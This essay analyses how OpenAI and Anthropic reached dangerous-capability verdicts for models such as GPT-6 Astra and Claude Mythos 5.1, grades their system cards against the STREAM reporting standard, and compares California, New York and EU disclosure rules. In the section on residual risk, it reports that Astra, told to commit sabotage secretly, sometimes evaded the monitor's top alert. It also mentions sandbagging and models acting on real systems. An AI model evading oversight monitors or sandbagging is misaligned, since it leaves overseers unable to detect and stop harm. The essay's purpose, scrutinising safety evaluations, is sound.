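OpenAI changed its verdict on Astra's cyber ability from "cannot rule out" to "crossed" in less than four weeks. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and experts' assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

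OpenAI acted immediately, even though the verdict was uncertain. It paused tasks and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and could call in security staff to interrupt the model. It also began moving tests into isolated environments and strengthening the encryption of the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. The company said it would also have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

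Over the next three weeks, it gathered the evidence for a firmer verdict. Contamination made Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench weak evidence. The newer version of that test was more convincing, as were the unguided attacks on a browser and an operating system. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI later published further comparisons with its previous model, including two from Irregular, the outside security company:

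| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI: breaking software like that in its internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Reverse engineering, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Whether the evidence fits the threshold's wording is debatable, because one of its two conditions requires attacks on "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's experts tested only two. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could have kept the verdict at "cannot rule out". OpenAI's verdict was still the better one, because Astra had successfully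 attacked real products, and two successes in two published attempts suggest that it could attack others.

The delays had more than one cause. In its September account, OpenAI links the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter rules for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold when it announced the verdict. OpenAI also says it delayed parts of Astra's release, but doesn't give the original date.

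OpenAI could release Astra on 3 September, two days after the verdict, because work on safeguards had begun almost four weeks earlier. At first, only a small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. The company also extended its internal monitoring to outside users, so a system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task when it detects a serious unauthorised action.

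A new model can cross a threshold soon after its predecessor fell short of it. In September, OpenAI found that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in November, less than eleven weeks later.

### Anthropic's move to overall risk reports

Anthropic used to rely more heavily on yes-or-no verdicts. For each model, it had to decide whether the model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it described its tests as ways to "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. GovAI recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

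Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, shifted the emphasis to Risk Reports. Anthropic must still address whether its models have crossed the thresholds, but it must now also estimate how much risk remains for each threat model after accounting for its protections, give an overall risk level, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of what has changed, usually in the system card.

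An overall assessment can capture changes in risk that a yes-or-no threshold might miss. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although no model had crossed a new threshold. The company had become less certain after its models' behaviour in cyber tests, including the incidents in which they acted on real systems.

However, "low" isn't defined by a number, and changing the label doesn't automatically trigger any particular safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes part of this problem, acknowledging that once safety depends on arguments, companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, objects that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

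The old thresholds were less firm than they looked, though. Until May 2026, for example, a model crossed the CB-2 threshold if it gave "significant help" to capable teams seeking weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. It argued that this wasn't the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

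The new wording, from 26 May, requires a model to replace scarce specialists, which is harder than providing significant help. But it also covers less destructive weapons than before, including those that could do about as much harm as COVID-19. The revision was defensible, because a threshold that nearly every model crosses can't identify the dangerous ones, and Anthropic had said it planned to make the change. Even so, if a company can rewrite a threshold after its model has met the literal wording, the threshold doesn't strictly bind the company.

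### Testing the approach on Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the revised CB-2 threshold, based mainly on experts' judgement. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. None of the experts rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

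Anthropic named two failings it considered disqualifying, besides the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model sometimes misrepresented earlier studies' findings, and it was badly calibrated on technical details. Reviewers found amounts wrong by a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored their limits on space and staff.

One exercise gave evidence for the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists on two teams were specialists in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.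 Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

CB-2 is about replacing specialists, so this is uncomfortably close to the threshold. It falls short because the task was defensive, the teams only wrote plans, and the specialists weren't among the few hundred best in the world. Specialists also noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had missed. But five teams are too few to show how much of the gap remains.

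Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed CB-2. They objected that the verdict depended too heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three in chemistry. They also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on its RNA design test. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that this gave the model between a tenth and a half of the humans' resources.

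Anthropic's own results provide some support for this. When the company gave the model 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, its performance improved on every measure. The earlier attempts may explain much of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget. A higher score might not have changed the verdict, because Mythos 5.1 had already passed the test.

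The reviewers' most serious complaint was that no outside organisation had checked the verdict on biological and chemical weapons, although METR had examined the model's ability to do AI research. Frontier Design Group worked with Anthropic on the crop exercise and Dyno Therapeutics scored the automated tests, but neither judged whether all the evidence supported the conclusion. The reviewers suggested giving an outside assessor the unpublished data and the chance to ask questions, as SecureBio had for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. This seems the best remedy, since a verdict based on private expert opinion is hard to check from a summary.

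Anthropic also acknowledges that the experts mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, whose failings may have been more pronounced than those of the final version. If so, their tests would make the final model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this slightly lowers its confidence and that it is working on the problem.

Anthropic reduced the consequences of a mistake by restricting the generally available version, Claude Fable 5.1, more than its policy required. It plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of biological work for a model that crosses CB-2, and it had already done much of that for this model. The verdict therefore affected the safeguards less than one might expect. It mattered more as information for other developers and governments, who have to decide how soon to prepare for models that can replace specialists.

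Anthropic was less cautious about manipulation, which it assesses in its framework for regulators. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range for the framework's second capability tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. But for the same reasons, the company can't rule the ability out. With known biological weapons, similar doubt led it to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

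### Judging the residual risk

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, whether to release it depends on the residual risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a probability for that risk. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic labeled the residual risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview in April and "low, but still not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 in September.

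A probability would be hard to calculate, partly because it depends on whether different safeguards fail together. Suppose a model refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a separate monitor blocks 90 of every 100 that it sees. If the failures are independent, 2 requests in 1,000 get through (0.02 × 0.10), but that rises to 20 in 1,000 if the monitor misses every request the model fails to refuse. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its monitors to make shared failures less likely, but it hasn't published an estimate of how often they still happen.

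OpenAI attacked Astra's safeguards with an automated search, one part of which used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. The search found new ways to get Astra to help with attacks, which the company then tried to block. Four private firms found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. These results are evidence that a successful attack takes skill and time, but they can't rule one out.

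The risk that Astra itself acts harmfully is harder to judge. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it steps in. For some customers' requests, it also can't connect the steps of a task or pause the work. When testers told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, it sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert, which pages the security team. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor when nobody told it to misbehave. OpenAI relies mainly on that good behaviour, with monitoring as a second layer, so the argument for release depends on how accurately the tests measure Astra's usual behaviour.

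### Who decides

For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership both relied on an internal safeguards report that contains more than the public version.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the team's responsibilities had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article was updated that day.

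The two accounts agree on much of the arrangement but differ on whether it is still a team. For the verdicts, it matters more whether anyone below the committee looks across all the categories. Specialists can judge a biology score well, but sandbagging or a faulty monitor could affect every category, and each specialist might assume somebody else was dealing with it. If the reported date is right, the change came about a week before OpenAI found it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra.

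At Anthropic, subject experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

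An outside review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so its own decision helps determine whether a review is required. The trust can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular ones. Anthropic also argues in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

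## What a published summary of results should report

Outsiders rarely see the evidence a safety committee weighed, so they can check its verdict only from the details in the system card. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 45% on a biology test, below a threshold of 54%. A reader can't judge that result without knowing how many questions the model refused, how many attempts it had, and when the developer chose the threshold.

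McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard list of such details in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It doesn't fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, but much of it would also suit tests of cyber or AI research abilities.

### How STREAM grades a report

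STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, what its scores can show, and what a question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote and checked the answers, and who or what graded the responses |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version took the test, which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried |
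| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed |

No test needs all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does. For a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, 20 criteria apply, and for an open-ended one, 23 do.

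On each criterion, a report earns nothing if it misses the minimum requirement, half a point if it meets the minimum, and a full point if it also includes most of the rest. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. Graders apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the last group once to the whole report.

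A developer gets credit only for information in the report itself. If the report leaves out the experts' scores on a public test, the developer gets no credit for those scores being in the original paper. This rule makes reports longer, but few readers will look up a dozen papers to interpret one table.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could get full marks for an honest description of a useless test, so a high grade is no evidence that the model is safe. The total is also a rough guide because every criterion has equal weight. Leaving out a confidence interval lowers the total as much as leaving out a forecast, although the interval matters far more when a test result is close to the threshold.

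### The contents list

Most of this list comes from STREAM, which covers outside testers only briefly and doesn't cover how well safeguards work. A reader needs information on both to judge a release.

1. Model version. The developer should identify the version it tested and state whether customers will get the same one. Testing often starts before training ends, and the earlier version may be weaker. In that case the developer should estimate the difference, for example by giving both versions a test that neither finds easy.

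2. Threat. The summary should identify the attacker, the harm and the ability the model would supply, and explain why the test is a fair stand-in for that ability. The attackers in STREAM's example are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. With that much detail, a reader can notice when an important step of the attack has no test.

3. How the developer made the test. This includes the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote and checked the answers, and a sample question. Format alone can change the conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of OpenAI's o3. On a version of SecureBio's virology test with one right answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which requires every correct statement, o3 scored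 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden the improvement. If a model grades the answers, the developer should name it and report how often it agrees with human graders, because models can favour answers from their own family.

4. Elicitation. Readers need the prompts, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and output. A low score is only as convincing as the effort behind it. "We used custom fine-tuning" is almost no help unless the developer describes the training data and method.

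5. Refusals. The developer should report how many questions the model declined, and the score both with refusals as wrong answers and with refusals as right ones. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the test hasn't settled the question.

6. Scores with uncertainty. An average shows typical behaviour, while the best run shows what a persistent user might get. Both need the number of runs, and the average needs an interval so that readers can tell a real difference from luck.

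7. Human baseline. "Expert" can mean a doctoral student or a specialist with 20 years in the field, so the summary should give the number of people, their training and how the developer recruited them. Their time limit, tools and pay matter too. Rushed or bored experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessors has the opposite weakness, because a series of small improvements can hide a high absolute level of ability.

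8. Threshold and the date of choosing it. A developer that picks a threshold after seeing the score can always put it on the convenient side. It can avoid that suspicion by publishing the threshold before the test or giving it to an outside body.

9. The result that would have changed the verdict. In STREAM's example, the developer would raise the risk level if the evidence met any three of five conditions, one of which is beating the average expert on at least two tests. A reader can check a verdict against a rule like that.

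10. Outside testers. Readers should know who tested the model, which version they had, for how long, and whether the developer could veto publication. Any disagreement with the developer belongs here.

11. Safeguards. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the case for release depends on its protections. The summary should report how testers attacked them and what got through. These results should be separate from the capability scores, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for ignorance.

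12. Known limits. These include the steps of an attack that the tests don't cover, disagreements among staff, and how much stronger the model might become as people find better ways to use it. STREAM also requires the length of time that staff had to consider the results before release, since a few hours would suggest a rushed decision.

A summary of an uplift trial should also include details such as how the researchers chose the task and how closely the participants resemble the attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend borrowing from medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which set out how to report a randomised trial.

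### What the law requires

California's reporting duties are in a single section of SB 53, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has the full text. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers simple facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of:

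- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

A system card that contains all this is enough. The law encourages developers to follow industry best practice but doesn't require it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. One paragraph of conclusions might therefore satisfy the law, even though it would fail most of STREAM's criteria.

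SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

This ban gives developers a reason to word their claims carefully. "The model scored below our threshold on four tests" is easier to defend than "the model can't help a novice". The ban could also encourage developers to publish fewer details, so that they have fewer statements to defend. A list of minimum contents would counter that, but SB 53 doesn't have one.

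SB 53 also does not require anyone to check the report. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. This is plausible because an official who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice a badly run test.

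New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the rewritten version as close to California's law, with a few important differences.

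The two laws have nearly identical rules for published summaries. The text on the New York State Senate site requires the same four summaries and has the same ban on misleading statements and the same rules on redaction. But it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk, and it raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

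The department also has broad powers to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York might be able to use them to specify what a summary of results must contain. This would be a more practical way to require something like STREAM than passing a new statute, because regulators could update the requirements as tests change.

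California's reports are public, while similar EU disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

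The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories can remove sensitive material.

| STREAM group | SB 53 and RAISE | EU report to the regulator | EU published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Summary of the risk assessment, with no link to individual tests | Risk modelling and sample outputs | High-level description |
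| Test construction and grading | Not required | Tasks and scoring method | Not required |
| Elicitation | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Performance | Summary of results, with no uncertainty | All relevant results | High-level results |
| Baselines | Not required | Human comparison where applicable | Not required |
| Interpretation | Steps under the framework, but not what would change the verdict | Reasons, and when they would stop holding | Not required |

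The version for the EU regulator is close to what STREAM recommends. California's version is published, so it reaches many more readers, but it contains much less detail. A regulator can demand more detail and keep it confidential, but it has limited staff, whereas any specialist can check a published report for mistakes. A developer that has already written the EU report could publish most of its description of the tests with little extra work.

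### Grading the biology part of the Astra card

GPT-6 Astra's system card is more detailed than any of these laws requires of a public summary. This table compares the card's reporting on its four tests of laboratory skill, which OpenAI uses for its High threshold, with STREAM. "Partial" includes a few cases where the card gives useful information but narrowly misses STREAM's minimum.

| STREAM item | Grade | What the card contains |
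|---|---|---|
| Ability and threat | Present | Novices making known threats, with laboratory skill as the bottleneck |
| What a score can show | Partial | A threshold for each test, but no date for it |
| Sample question and answer | Missing | General descriptions only |
| Number of questions | Present | 322, 108, 60 and 156 |
| Answer format and scoring | Present for the two multiple-choice tests, partial for the others | Formats for all four, but no scoring rule for written answers |
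| Answer key and checks | Present for two tests, partial for two | Expert review of the virology test and TroubleshootingBench |
| Grader, grading process and agreement | Missing for the two open-ended tests | No mention of whether people or a model graded them |
| Model version | Partial | Scores for "Astra", with no confirmation that this is the released version |
| Active safeguards | Partial | Effect of refusals, but nothing about attempts to get around them |
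| Elicitation | Missing | One general sentence about prompts and scaffolding |
| Main scores | Present | Raw and refusal-adjusted |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Missing | No intervals in the text |
| Results under other conditions | Missing | No helpful-only scores on these four tests |
| Human sample | Partial for three tests, missing for one | 36, 19 and 12 experts, but no number for the tacit knowledge test |
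| Human scores | Partial | Thresholds based on experts' results, without intervals |
| Human test conditions | Missing | No time limits, tools or pay |
| Conclusion and evidence | Present | Three of four scores above their thresholds, so High as a precaution |
| What would change the verdict | Partial | Laboratory trials might, but no specific result |
| Forecast | Partial | More effort could reveal more ability, but no time frame |
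| Time to consider results | Missing | No dates for the biology review |
| Uncertainty or disagreement | Partial | Possible saturation, but nothing about disagreements |

The virology test scores about 10 of its 20 applicable points. A strict grader would give it 8, treating the entries on model version, active safeguards, the forecast and what would change the verdict as missing. ProtocolQA scores about 9 of 23, mainly because three more criteria apply to its grading and the card meets none of them.

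Astra's results have no labels showing how each test was scored, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In an appendix on two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI labels three of the tests "pass@1" and the tacit knowledge test "cons@32". Normally, "pass@1" means the success rate on a single attempt, and "cons@32" means that the most common of 32 answers is scored. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time averages 0.6 points on single attempts but nearly always gets the full point from a vote. A reader has to guess that the same methods apply to Astra.

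The appendix also shows why intervals matter. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit knowledge test, less than one point below the 80% threshold. With only 60 questions, the usual 95% interval would run from about 69% to 89%, so the test can't establish which side of the threshold the model is on, though OpenAI treats the model as High anyway. OpenAI does report an interval elsewhere in the same card, where it gives Astra's success rate against jailbreaks on the most severe biology requests as 98.2%, with a range from 96.8% to 99.5%.

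OpenAI's reporting on the four Critical tests is better in some respects. It lists the tools for some of them, gives scores for both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of the model on three, and explains how the tasks differ from real weapons design. But it doesn't explain why there is no human comparison or state how many results above a threshold would have led to a Critical verdict. The second omission is the most important in the biology part, because OpenAI cites low scores on these tests as its reason for not requiring stronger safeguards.

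The card is strong on the two subjects that STREAM largely leaves out. It summarises SecureBio's work and describes the safeguards at length, but it doesn't state how long SecureBio had access to the model.

Most of the missing details would take a sentence or two each. OpenAI presumably knows who graded the answers, how many times it ran each test and how long the experts had, and none of those facts would help an attacker.

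### What to withhold, and how to say so

A summary shouldn't teach anyone to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving out, for example, detailed information on acquiring weapons, on critical steps of an attack, and on specific pathogens when it isn't widely known. A summary should also leave out working jailbreaks and unrepaired software flaws. To avoid revealing such flaws, OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into.

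Developers can decide whether to publish a detail by considering what an attacker could do with it. Knowing that 19 scientists took a test, or that a model scored 45% on it, doesn't help anyone grow a virus, but a full question about a dangerous procedure and the model's best answer might. Developers can often publish part of that material. STREAM's sample question blacks out the pathogen and the steps, but readers can still see how difficult the task is and how much detail a good answer needs.

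Deciding how much detail to publish is harder for results about safeguards. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests about toxins but only 70% of those about viruses, publishing both numbers would show attackers where to focus, while publishing only the average would hide a serious weakness from everyone else. The developer should fix the weakness first if it can, publish the average, and give the breakdown to an outside body.

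STREAM's main solution to secrecy is for the developer to show the withheld material to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and print that organisation's confirmation in the report. The report then loses no marks under STREAM for the omission. The confirmation's value depends on the organisation's expertise and independence, but it is much better than the developer's word alone.

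OpenAI's Astra card discloses that the company withheld its three attack scenarios from publication and showed them to outsiders, but it doesn't name the outsiders or print a statement from them.

SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

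If a developer leaves details out of the summary, it should describe the kind of material omitted, give the reason, name whoever has seen it, and state whether any of it points towards a different verdict. Saying only that some details were omitted for safety reasons is too vague to be useful. The developer should also separate commercial reasons from safety reasons, because readers may be more willing to accept secrecy about a pathogen than about a prompt. If the reason is temporary, as with an unrepaired flaw, the developer can promise to publish the details once the danger has passed.

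### A model summary of one test

The company, model, test and numbers in this example are all invented.

Alder Labs can't rule out that its model Alder 4 gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, so the company applies the same safeguards as it would if the model had crossed the threshold.

The threat is a small group whose members have undergraduate training but can't get laboratory procedures to work. The test, BenchFix, has 200 short-answer questions about failed procedures. Nine molecular biologists wrote the questions and four others checked the answers. In a typical question, a reaction that copies DNA produces nothing, and the primers melt at 58 °C but the step in which they should attach runs at 72 °C. The correct answer is to lower the temperature of that step to about 55 °C. A grading model marked the tested model's answers, and two biologists who checked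 100 of them agreed with its marks on 94.

Alder tested the released version and a helpful-only version, with monitors off. Both had web search and 20 minutes for a single attempt at each question. Four repeat runs of the helpful-only version scored between 50.0% and 54.5%.

| | Correct answers | Refusals | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 92 | 30 | 46.0% (61.0% with refusals as correct) | 39.1% to 52.9% (raw score) |
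| Helpful-only version | 104 | 0 | 52.0% | 45.1% to 58.9% |
| Helpful-only version, outside laboratory's run | 108 | 0 | 54.0% | 47.1% to 60.9% |

The threshold is 55%, the 80th percentile of scores from 24 biologists with doctorates, whom Alder recruited from two universities. They had eight hours, web access without AI, and a bonus for high scores. On 3 March, a week before testing began, Alder gave the outside laboratory the threshold and a rule for interpreting Alder's own run of the helpful-only version. Under that rule, the verdict would have been "not crossed" if the whole interval was below 55% (96 or fewer correct answers) and "crossed" if it was above 55% (124 or more).

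The outside laboratory had the model for three weeks and could publish without Alder's approval, except for hazardous details. It also sent 1,000 dangerous requests to the released version with all safeguards on. The model refused 970, and a monitor blocked 24 of the other 30. The remaining six, or 0.6%, got through (95% interval: 0.2% to 1.3%).

Alder has withheld the other 199 questions and the names of two pathogens because they could help an attacker. The outside laboratory has read all the withheld material and confirms that it matches the description here and gives no reason to change the verdict.

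BenchFix doesn't test whether a novice could carry out the advice, and a different group of biologists might have produced a different threshold. Seven staff members considered the results for 12 days, and one thought the model had already crossed the threshold. Alder expects better tools to add 5 to 10 points to the score within six months, which could put the whole interval above 55%.

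## How good the published summaries have been

Two outside groups have graded developers' safety documents on a large scale. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored what companies promise in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded what companies do and report. Both gave low marks to even the top-scoring companies. Neither scored individual system cards item by item, as a STREAM review would, so judging the reporting also requires comparing the cards themselves.

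### What the frameworks promise

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework one of seven marks per criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion:

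| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best promises |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve most easily because they already have good examples to copy. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Thresholds are harder to improve because there is little good practice to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept.

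The totals are low partly because the benchmark uses practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They also checked whether each promise exists but didn't judge its quality, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it was set too high to catch a dangerous model.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one of them from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Two or three such judgement calls would reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looked beyond frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

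SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores. But the scores are now dated, because they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What companies do and report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

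| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The last column is the most useful one for judging a system card, because it covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its elicitation, its uplift trials and how far it lets outsiders check the results. The overall grade is a weak guide to the quality of a system card because it also depends on things like military contracts, whistleblower policies, whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

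The trend in the overall grades is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with 2.28 points, when a C+ needs 2.3, and the institute calls the result a C+ in one place in its text. Assuming five experts graded each area, OpenAI would have reached 2.3 if two of them had each graded it one step higher in one area. The institute had also added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its testing.

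The larger changes in rank are more convincing. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, didn't answer the survey.

The index and the SaferAI study agree on many weaknesses, such as vague thresholds and a lack of independent oversight. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it graded frameworks, although its experts assigned their own grades.

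### What is usually there and what is usually missing

The institute's indicator on dangerous capability tests records what each company published about one leading model. An earlier sheet, from winter 2025, recorded the same information for eight companies, so comparing the two shows which gaps have closed.

Most of the progress came from Meta. For Llama 4, Meta said it had tested for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it gave no method, scope or verdict. For Muse Spark, a 2026 model, it published 19 pages on those risks alone. It concluded that the model reached its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also reported tests of AI research ability for the first time, which raised the number of companies doing so from three to four.

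Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had two chemistry experts examine Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no tests for catastrophic risks in either period.

The four companies with the fullest reports usually do well at naming the risk category, stating a verdict, comparing the model with its predecessor, and explaining at least some of their elicitation. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had 12 tries at each hacking challenge, and Meta gave its model a standard set of attack tools and up to 30 tries.

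But a document gets credit in the index for describing elicitation anywhere in its text, which can hide large gaps. For example, OpenAI's later Astra card describes the tools and attempts for several cyber tests but includes almost nothing about elicitation for its four tests of laboratory skill.

The index's experts identified three omissions that nearly all companies share:

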